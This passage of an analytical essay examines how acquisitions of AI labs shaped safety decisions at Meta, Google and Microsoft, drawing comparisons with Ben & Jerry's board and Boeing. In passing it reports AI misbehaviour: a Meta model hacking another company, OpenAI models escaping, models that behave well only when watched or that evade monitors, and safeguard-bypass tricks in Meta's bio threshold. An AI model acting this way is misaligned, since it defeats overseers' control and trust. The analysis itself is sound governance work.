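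Wang is also responsible for making the models succeed. Meta expects capital investments of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total. Witman reports that Wang recalls the chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly taking him aside in late 2025 to tell him that "this model has to work". Wang therefore decides whether safety requires a costly delay that he would have to answer for. Confidential complaints about violations of the framework also go to him, the director and Meta's internal governance staff.

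Some numerical rules reduce his discretion. In one test of hacking ability, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If it reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk until it has passed through harder tests. Since one success in ten attempts is enough, a model that solves a challenge on only 13% of its attempts would reach that rate:

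1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The rule is cautious, but an illustrative standard for biological weapons is looser. A model has to refuse dangerous questions or answer them safely at least 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when someone uses a known trick to get round its safeguards. The experiment at Scale suggests that persistent people would get round the safeguards more often than the known tricks do. Meta says it may set a higher standard for a more dangerous model.

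Scale's former researchers have applied the framework several times. In April, Meta judged the remaining risk of Muse Spark acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same risk ratings to a version in which several agents work on a problem together. In July, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards in some areas, and "moderate or lower" for loss of control. It released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area.

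The July report is some evidence that the process matters, since the staff gave the model an unwelcome rating and published it. But Meta has not disclosed a case in which Wang delayed a launch or cancelled a model because of the framework, so the public record doesn't show what he would give up for safety.

An incident in August may have tested the framework in another way. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) covers an essay that Zuckerberg published, according to the headline, "days after his model hacked another company". Meta has promised to update a model's preparedness report promptly after a major incident. A revised report with a higher rating would be good evidence that the safety staff can change the company's official judgement even when the change is embarrassing. A moderate rating for loss of control would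 be consistent with such an incident, because a model can break into a computer without being able to evade Meta's monitors.

### Closed models, then some open ones

Seven weeks after the deal, Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* noted that he suggested Meta would be careful about what it made open source. In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, ending its practice of releasing the weights of its leading models.

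*Superintelligence Strategy* gives some reason to credit Wang, because its argument implies that companies shouldn't publish the weights of models that would help terrorists. The argument doesn't extend to other models, and Wang had no general objection to open ones. In 2024 Scale built a version of Llama for the American military, which it could do because Meta had published the weights.

Meta had a strong commercial reason to close its models. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, write that Meta began to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta was testing a paid service that would compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by letting other companies build on Muse Spark. Meta would find it harder to charge for a model that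 customers could download and run themselves. The researchers from those three companies were also used to closed models, so they may have regarded secrecy as normal.

Safety could still have played a part. Meta judged Muse Spark acceptable inside its own assistant, where it can block users and repair the safeguards. It would have had to judge a downloadable copy separately.

Meta's next announcement makes safety less likely to have been its main reason for closing the first Muse Spark. On 10 August 2026, Meta said it was opening the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If Meta had closed the first Muse Spark because it was too dangerous, it would have had to explain why a version of a newer and presumably more capable model was safe to open four months later. One explanation might be that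 the open version lacks some abilities. A commercial motive fits the announcement more easily, because a company that closed its models to sell access to them could open one whenever it had a better model to sell.

The policy has not settled since. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. The EU's AI Act gives Meta little reason to, because the Act's exemptions for open models do not extend to the most powerful ones. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model at what it calls the frontier, in two versions. According to a VentureBeat headline that Witman links to, other companies could build on only the weaker one. Meta may have held back the stronger version for safety, because it was expensive to run, or to stop competitors from copying it.

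There are both safety and commercial reasons to keep a powerful model closed, so a closed release doesn't show which Meta acted on. A better test would be whether Meta withheld a model that it could sell at a large profit but that Wang's staff considered dangerous even in Meta's own apps, because that decision would be hard to explain commercially.

### Zuckerberg's own theory of safety

Zuckerberg set out his view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, fourteen months after hiring Wang. He accepts that AI might endanger humanity but thinks the solution is to give superintelligence to as many people as possible, so that no company, government or machine can dominate the rest. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that others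 were discussing.

He uses lawyers as an example. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, where everyone's AI would help find and fix weaknesses.

The analogy works when each side's advantage cancels out the other's, but it works less well for attacks that are easier to carry out than to prevent. Suppose that each year one user in ten million would succeed in starting an epidemic with AI's help. A million users would produce about one such epidemic a decade. A billion would produce about a hundred a year, and everyone else's good intentions would not undo them. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and that governments can restrict the physical materials. He also thinks biological attacks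 have been rare enough to justify humility about the risk, and would adjust if harmful examples started to appear. If the fear is of a single catastrophic epidemic, adjusting after examples appear could be too late.

Wang in his paper and Zuckerberg in his essay both argue that America should lead and restrict chip exports, and both distrust a monopoly on superintelligence. Wang and his co-authors wanted governments to check each other and to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from individuals, whereas Zuckerberg wants individuals to check each other and warns against restricting what they can use.

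The two also disagree about AI that improves itself. Wang's paper treats it as a likely route to losing control and as grounds for rival governments to intervene. Zuckerberg argues that any laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. He would keep people in charge by directing most of the industry's computing power to their goals. He would also have laboratories watch self-improving systems closely and respond together to any sign of harmful behaviour. He does not think it is inherently harmful for an AI system to pursue its own goals as long as people hold the balance of power.

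Parts of Zuckerberg's argument are hard to reconcile with Meta's own framework. He reasons that billions of people will adopt AI agents only if they can trust them, so widespread adoption would show that Meta had solved alignment. But Meta's safety staff test for models that behave well only when they know someone is watching. Such a model could satisfy billions of users until it had a chance to behave differently, so widespread adoption would not rule it out.

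Meta thus takes loss of control seriously in its testing but treats concentrated power as the greater threat in its strategy. Wang runs the testing, and Zuckerberg sets the strategy, based on an opinion that closely resembles the one he gave for open release in 2024. Nothing public shows whether Wang argued against the essay, helped write it, or changed his mind after joining Meta.

Zuckerberg also announced a limit on both men's authority. Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that nobody, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence. This oversight is more than DeepMind's founders obtained from Google in years of negotiation, and Meta offered it without a seller demanding it. Pressure from the White House, which was seeking similar promises, may have contributed. By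 September, Meta had signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The board's independence is also limited because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who set stricter criteria than he wants. He has not said whether a director who finds that a model fails the criteria can stop its release or only report the failure.

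## Comparable deals in other industries

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal gave Ben & Jerry's a board that could block Unilever's decisions, a protection DeepMind's founders never obtained against Google. The board's members have since taken Unilever to court twice. Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas is relevant to whether managers who arrive through an acquisition can change how the buyer treats danger. Both deals are more than 25 years old, so we can follow their effects for much longer than those of any AI deal.

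### The contract behind Ben & Jerry's board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending. Unilever (2000) announced that it would pay $43.60 a share, or $326 million in all. The sellers negotiated a special board to protect what the company called its social mission. The board's powers are public because Cohen (2022) attached the merger agreement to a court filing, *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*.

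Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Seven belonged to independent directors, who nominated their own successors, and Unilever had to elect their nominees. An outside company called Meadowbrook Lane picked two directors, Unilever picked one, and the last seat went to Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The independent directors had a majority, whereas DeepMind's leaders later asked for only three independent seats out of nine.

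The Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. A majority could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that it would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and made the final decision on the annual business plan. It could also dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors, so the board could not protect a chief executive who sided with it.

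| Matter | Who decides | Who could sue, apart from the companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an independent director | A majority of the independent directors | Any director in office just before the breach |
| Appointing an independent director | A majority of the independent directors | Any such director, or the rejected nominee |
| Social mission and brand | The board | Nobody named |
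| Dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consultation | Nobody named |
| Minimum staffing, a base in Vermont and a living wage | The contract fixes them | Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together |

The contract thus let directors sue to defend their seats, but it did not name anyone who could sue to defend the board's authority over the mission. Ben & Jerry's had signed the contract and could in theory sue, but Unilever owned the company.

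### What the board achieved

The fullest account of the board's successes comes from its own side. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the directors prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients, and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. These decisions cost Unilever fairly little for a company of its size, and some may have increased sales.

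Ben & Jerry's had to give its foundation $1.1 million a year, adjusted by a formula for inflation and for growth in the volume of ice cream sold. If prices rose by half and sales volume doubled, the payment would rise to $3.3 million. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, an average of about $2.8 million a year. A formula leaves the owner little to dispute, but after ten years Unilever could stop the payments if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it.

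The first serious conflict began in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In response, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company in 2022. Legal Insurrection (2022), a partisan legal blog, reported that the buyer obtained the right to use the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic. Ben & Jerry's directors, who had a veto over trademark licences, sued in July. The judge considered the harm they feared too speculative and refused to halt the deal, although the companies had agreed in the merger agreement that any breach would cause irreparable damage.

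The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to organisations the chair would choose, and pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to a company that buys from Palestinian farmers. But JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* noted that the ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank. The directors had used their right to sue to win a substantial payment for their causes, but they had lost the decision they went to court over.

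### How the owner regained control

The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements about the war in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later added that Unilever had stopped a post criticising Donald Trump's policies. Unilever denies censoring anyone. Earlier in 2024, its chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had described the board as independent and said that "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024).

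The directors also say that a Unilever executive told Dave Stever, then chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, to "fix your board" or lose his job, and that Unilever moved to replace him in March 2025. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. If the directors are right, their veto over the chief executive's actions gave them much less control than it appeared to in 2000, because he had more to fear from Unilever than from them.

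Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he said the merger agreement had protected the company's independence for more than twenty years and that this independence was now gone.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. Within days Magnum introduced new rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the limit ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the board's eight members had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

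The contract forbade the owner to remove independent directors, so Magnum declared them ineligible under changes that included a term limit. In a statement quoted by VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, Magnum called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The directors say the changes amount to removal. Unilever's chief lawyer on the original deal had once said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," but the term limit came close to doing that.

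In August 2026 the judge in the second case, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes the ruling that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments they say Unilever missed. The surviving claims match the contract fairly closely, in that directors can sue over their seats but can't ask the court to rule on who controls the mission.

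Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it would replace its foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old foundation has lost its funding and plans to close at the end of 2026.

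Ben & Jerry's still campaigns under its owner, Magnum. In *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, Brady (2026) reports that the brand's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, has commented on democracy and the American midterm elections, and that sales had grown by 9% in the year to date. Senf has breakfast with the cofounder, Ben Cohen, every six to eight weeks but says Cohen has no formal role. The social mission has partly survived, but managers who answer to Magnum now decide what it requires.

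### What makes an independent board enforceable

The dispute has led corporate lawyers to ask whether the arrangement was designed to last, according to Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026). The arrangement lasted about twenty years, longer than any safeguard in the AI deals, and better drafting could have closed several of the gaps that led to its failure.

The most important change would be to let directors sue in their own names over every power the contract gives them. The lawyers who drafted the contract in 2000 gave Morgan and Furman that right over staffing and wages and made Unilever pay their legal costs, so they knew how to do this. The contract should also have set the qualifications for directors and required the board's consent to change them. Without such terms, an AI company that is barred from dismissing its safety board could require every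 member to hold a security clearance that only the company can sponsor, and then decline to sponsor it.

A board with full legal standing can still lose because courts are slow. The second lawsuit is more than two years old and has not reached trial. An AI developer that releases a model every six months would have released four in that time. A board is therefore much stronger if the owner cannot act without its consent, since the owner then has to go to court. For example, an outside trustee could hold one of two digital keys needed to copy a model's weights out of the laboratory. That would not stop the company from using a dangerous model internally, so the contract would need a separate rule for internal use.

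Strong protection also means that nobody can correct directors who choose their own successors if they are wrong or behave badly. Magnum accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reported that an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls at the foundation, which disputes the findings. A neutral arbitrator with the power to remove a director for misconduct would deal with such accusations without letting the owner judge its own critics.

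These lessons about drafting apply to AI companies, but the owner has more at stake. Unilever could lose an argument about an ice cream flavour with little effect on its other products, while a dispute over AI could affect nearly everything Google sells. An owner with more to lose will look harder for a way around the contract. Ben & Jerry's directors could also see when Unilever had blocked a statement, but an AI board might never learn about a model that the company used only internally.

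### Boeing after McDonnell Douglas

Boeing completed its purchase of McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, in August 1997. Employees joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, kept his job. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became president and chief operating officer, and he and John McDonnell joined the board as two of the company's largest individual shareholders.

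Stonecipher became Boeing's chief executive in December 2003, after Condit resigned over a scandal about military contracts. In 2004 Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change the company's culture so that it was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Executives rarely state such an intention this openly, and no one has made a comparable admission about any of the AI deals.

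Boeing's priorities did change in those years. Its engineers and technicians went on strike for 40 days in 2000. In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main airliner factories, to Chicago. To reduce the cost of developing the 787, it had suppliers design and build large sections of the aircraft. The 787 reached its first customer more than three years late. Not everyone from McDonnell Douglas supported this approach. John Hart-Smith, an engineer from that company, warned colleagues in 2001 that heavy outsourcing would pass the profits to suppliers and leave Boeing with the risks.

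Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed pressure over costs and deadlines, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and Boeing's concealment of information from regulators and airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a financial reason to play down how much the new model differed from the old one.

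The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The House report cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to set up found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. These reviews are strong evidence that Boeing's safety culture was poor two decades after the merger, but much weaker evidence that the merger caused it, because nobody carried out a comparable review in 1996.

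### Objections to the Boeing story

The delay between the merger and the first crash is a serious problem for the theory. Boeing launched the 737 MAX fourteen years after the 1997 merger, and the first crash came seven years later. If 8% of employees had left each year, only 31% of Boeing's 1997 workforce would have remained at the launch, and 17% at the first crash. A culture can survive that much turnover only if staff keep teaching it to newcomers for two decades.

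Executives from outside McDonnell Douglas also made many of the decisions. Condit, who had led the development of Boeing's successful 777, agreed to the merger and moved the headquarters. Alan Mulally, another Boeing engineer, ran the airliner division from 1998 to 2006. James McNerney, the chief executive who launched the 737 MAX, had come from 3M. His successor, Dennis Muilenburg, who was chief executive when the crashes happened, had started at Boeing as an intern in 1985. McNerney and Stonecipher had both spent years at General Electric, then widely admired for its attention to costs and profits. Boeing might have adopted that style of management without the merger.

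Competition with Airbus accounts for much of Boeing's rush. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. The A320 stands higher and did not need the same solution.

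Boeing's earlier safety record was also flawed. One 737 crashed in 1991 and another in 1994, killing 157 people in total. Boeing argued that the pilots might have been responsible for the second crash, but American investigators eventually concluded that a rudder fault had probably caused both.

The merger probably made Boeing pay more attention to costs, since Stonecipher said he wanted this and had the authority to make it happen. The merger's contribution to the crashes is much less certain. If the usual story is right, the acquired company's view prevailed even in factories it had never run, because its leader got a senior post. DeepMind's leader got a similar opportunity when Google merged its laboratories. But Stonecipher was asking Boeing to do what many shareholders already wanted, whereas a leader who wants to delay a profitable model has to resist shareholder pressure. Boeing is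 therefore better evidence that acquired teams can make a company less cautious than that they can make it more cautious.

The FAA relies on Boeing's own employees to certify aircraft, and AI developers similarly do much of the safety testing of their own models. An employee who certifies an aircraft and one who tests a model for dangerous abilities both depend on a company that wants a favourable result.

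Aviation differs in having a long record of accidents and a regulator that can ground aircraft. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and it stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months.

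AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to make such an estimate. If each new frontier model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that fifty releases would pass without one. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a risk that large would show up within days. Smaller incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in 2026, can be counted as near misses, but nobody knows how many of them to expect for each catastrophe. Boeing went 21 years between its merger and the first 737 MAX crash, and for most of that time outsiders could see little in its accident record to suggest that its safety culture had changed.

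## Does the acquirer's view always prevail?

A pessimist about these deals could argue that the acquirer's view of catastrophe risk wins in the end, whatever the acquired team believes. The argument has four premises:

- The owner keeps the final decision.
- The owner's interests favour faster development and wider use of AI.
- Staff who disagree with the owner adapt or leave.
- Nobody can enforce a negotiated safeguard against the owner.

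If all four premises hold, an acquired team can delay a decision the owner cares about but can't determine the outcome. A single exception would disprove "always", so the more useful questions are where each premise fails and whether it fails on decisions that affect catastrophe risk.

The argument also equates the owner's view with the owner's interests. A chief executive might privately put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still launch every model on schedule because shareholders expect it. All four premises could be true of that company, yet its decisions would go against both the chief executive's view of the risk and the acquired team's.

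### Who has the final decision

The owner of an acquired company legally has the final say, but it acts through managers, who can come from the acquired company. Harry Stonecipher, who ran McDonnell Douglas before Boeing bought it, later became Boeing's chief executive. Nobody from an acquired AI laboratory has risen that high at Google, Microsoft or Meta. Hassabis came closest, with more than three years in charge of Google's most advanced models.

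Owners also lack the time to decide everything. If 200 questions come up at an acquired laboratory in a year and the acquirer's chief executive decides five of them, the laboratory leader's view prevails on the other 195. But those five will probably include the largest launches and contracts, where a disagreement about catastrophe risk matters most.

An owner can also reassign a post it has delegated, as Alphabet did when Hassabis became chairman. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the change followed model delays and several high-profile departures. According to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), Pichai said the reshuffle would accelerate work on AGI. Hassabis said he wanted the new role, so this may not be a case of an owner removing a cautious leader.

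### Whether owners always want speed

Zuckerberg gave a counter-example from his own company in September 2026. He wrote that Meta had held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Google's decision to withhold Gemini 4 Argon is a second example, and the evidence for it isn't limited to a chief executive's description of his own restraint.

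*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Zuckerberg's view that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe. He explains that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. This is plausible for accidents a company could survive and pay for, such as an agent that leaks its customers' files.

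An owner's financial interests favour caution about ordinary accidents but can favour speed when the danger is a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion can earn an extra $30 billion by launching a model now instead of testing it for six more months, but the early launch carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 trillion, far more than the $30 billion gain. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected financial loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, and the launch leaves them $10 billion better off on average.

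### Staff who neither adapt nor leave

Shane Legg was still writing about the dangers of AGI eleven years after Google bought his company. Suleyman sounded more alarmed after he joined Microsoft than before. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement about tools for slowing AI development, eventually had 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies who objected to the industry's pace but kept their jobs.

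So the premise is false as it stands. But the pessimist needs only the weaker premise that people who disagree don't get to decide. Alex Turner's campaign against the Pentagon contract fits this. Hundreds of Google's staff opposed the contract and kept their jobs, but Google signed it anyway.

People who leave can still have influence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The timing doesn't prove that Coxon persuaded him. A resignation might have less influence after an acquisition, because an owner who expects a third of the acquired staff to leave within a year may hardly notice one more.

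### Safeguards that someone could enforce

Ben & Jerry's independent board lasted about twenty years and won a settlement worth millions from Unilever, although its owner eventually bypassed the board. In AI, the best counter-example is a contract between two separate companies. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself, and Microsoft started its superintelligence programme only after the companies renegotiated. The restriction served OpenAI's commercial interests and may have had little to do with safety, but it bound a much richer company because OpenAI had its own directors and could go to court.

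DeepMind had no such independence once Google owned it. The premise therefore holds for promises made to a subsidiary, but often not for those made to an outsider.

The corrected argument supports a narrower conclusion than the pessimist wanted. An owner will usually get its way on a question it cares about, unless someone it can't replace has the right to refuse.

### Laboratories that nobody bought

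An acquired team's view can also lose for reasons unrelated to the deal, such as competition. If competition pushed every laboratory in the same direction, independent laboratories should have moved too. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious comparison, since nobody has bought either.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei, as did Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind. Hassabis thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). After twelve years under Google, he still publicly supported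 a slowdown, as the heads of independent laboratories did.

The labs had also become less cautious together. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses before Google changed its own rules, and no acquirer made OpenAI do it.

The contrast was sharper in early 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and ended up in a legal fight with the government, while Google signed. Ownership may help explain the difference, but OpenAI, which is independent like Anthropic, made its own agreement with the Pentagon. A sale therefore can't be the whole explanation for Google's decision.

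The comparison is also weak because these laboratories aren't independent of large companies either. Microsoft has long been OpenAI's partner and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. An investor can't dismiss the chief executive as easily as an owner can, but it can decline to invest in the next funding round.

### Slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier* describes companies as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A coordinated slowdown would relieve that pressure, but it needs nearly everyone to join. If five laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance of all five agreeing would be only 33% (0.8⁵). If each had a 90% chance, it would be 59%.

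Zuckerberg declined, writing that every laboratory had the responsibility and ability to choose a safe pace for itself. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, applied game theory to his refusal and argued that a coordinated effort fails if one party doesn't comply. By October, when Forlini wrote, Meta's models had reached the frontier, so the other laboratories could no longer ignore the company.

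Google's behaviour is hard to interpret because it would keep building whether its management thought Hassabis was wrong about the danger or agreed with him but thought Meta would never stop. Zuckerberg's view prevails at Meta because he controls the company, and competition may also give his view some influence over Google and Microsoft.

Coordination also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the public replies to Amodei's essay and the July statement by employees. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

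Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let laboratories discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said he would never agree to an exemption. The plaintiffs would let companies slow down only on their own, which is the most damaging way for them to do it.

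### Sellers, buyers and changes of mind

Founders who agree to sell may differ from founders who don't. Suppose half of all safety-minded founders would eventually compromise under commercial pressure, and these founders are three times as likely to sell as the others. Then 75% of the founders who sell would go on to compromise even if the sale had no effect on them, and someone who studied only acquired laboratories would wrongly attribute this to the acquirers.

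DeepMind's founders only partly fit this explanation. They turned down a bigger payout from Facebook and later spent years planning to leave Google, which people ready to compromise were unlikely to do. But they stayed when the talks with Google collapsed. Suleyman fits better. Before Microsoft hired him, he was planning to train models a hundred times larger than the leading ones, so Microsoft didn't have to persuade him to build quickly.

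Buyers also differ in which conditions they will accept. Zuckerberg refused DeepMind's conditions, so that badly matched pair never made a deal. The deals that did happen probably involved less disagreement than random pairings of laboratories and buyers would have.

A leader may also change position because of the evidence. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that concern about AI evading human control had intensified in the days around Amodei's essay. Altman and Musk had no new owner to please when they backed a slowdown, so events explain their timing better than any acquisition does. Hassabis is a weaker example of a change of mind, since his warnings began before Google bought DeepMind.

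His position on military work did change. He said this was because the world had become more dangerous, which would explain why he wanted to work with governments but not why Google accepted a contract without a veto.

### If DeepMind had stayed independent

DeepMind could have refused to sell in 2014, or left Google later with the $5 billion its leaders were trying to raise. Either way it would have needed money, and OpenAI's history is the best guide to where it might have found it. OpenAI began without an owner, and by 2019 it had formed a partnership with Microsoft, which had the computers OpenAI needed. An independent DeepMind would probably have found a similar partner, perhaps Google itself.

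Outside Google, DeepMind would have paid more for computing power. If 60% of a $1 billion annual budget covered computing at Google's internal cost, and an outside customer paid 50% more, the same research would cost $1.3 billion a year. At that rate, $5 billion would last less than four years instead of five. DeepMind would have had to find customers within that time. OpenAI and Anthropic both came to depend on selling access to their models.

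Independence could have helped or hurt DeepMind's safety work. A company short of chips has fewer to spare for experiments that don't improve its products, and one short of cash has more reason to launch early. But DeepMind's own board would have decided whether to sell to the Pentagon, and a contract with a partner would have been easier to enforce than a promise from an owner. Independence would probably have done more to protect the promise about weapons than to slow AI development.

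### Three acquirers in late 2026

Google, Microsoft and Meta can be compared directly because they faced several of the same public choices that autumn, starting with Amodei's proposal. Microsoft was not a defendant in the lawsuit over the proposal, but Suleyman had separately called for leading laboratories to coordinate on safety.

On 29 September, Pichai and Zuckerberg signed a voluntary accord at the White House with President Trump and the leaders of several other companies. Nobody from Microsoft was among the signers listed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press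 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Six weeks later, the three companies split the other way. Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Microsoft signed after a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, which the company's president, Brad Smith, joined by video.

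| Question | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | Hassabis supported it | Suleyman wanted coordination on safety | Zuckerberg rejected it |
| White House accord, September | Pichai signed | Not among the reported signers | Zuckerberg signed |
| Paris Call, November | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Something held back for safety | Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public | No known case | Muse agent, for several months, by Zuckerberg's account |

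Microsoft would rank as the most worried of the three companies based on the Paris Call alone, and as the least worried based on the White House accord alone. Neither ranking matches what the companies held back. Microsoft signed the document that mentions loss of control but is not known to have held anything back, although it also had fewer frontier models of its own to withhold.

The Paris Call required little of the developers that signed it. Under the full text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. But they need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test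 some of its models could sign without changing anything. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked real force.

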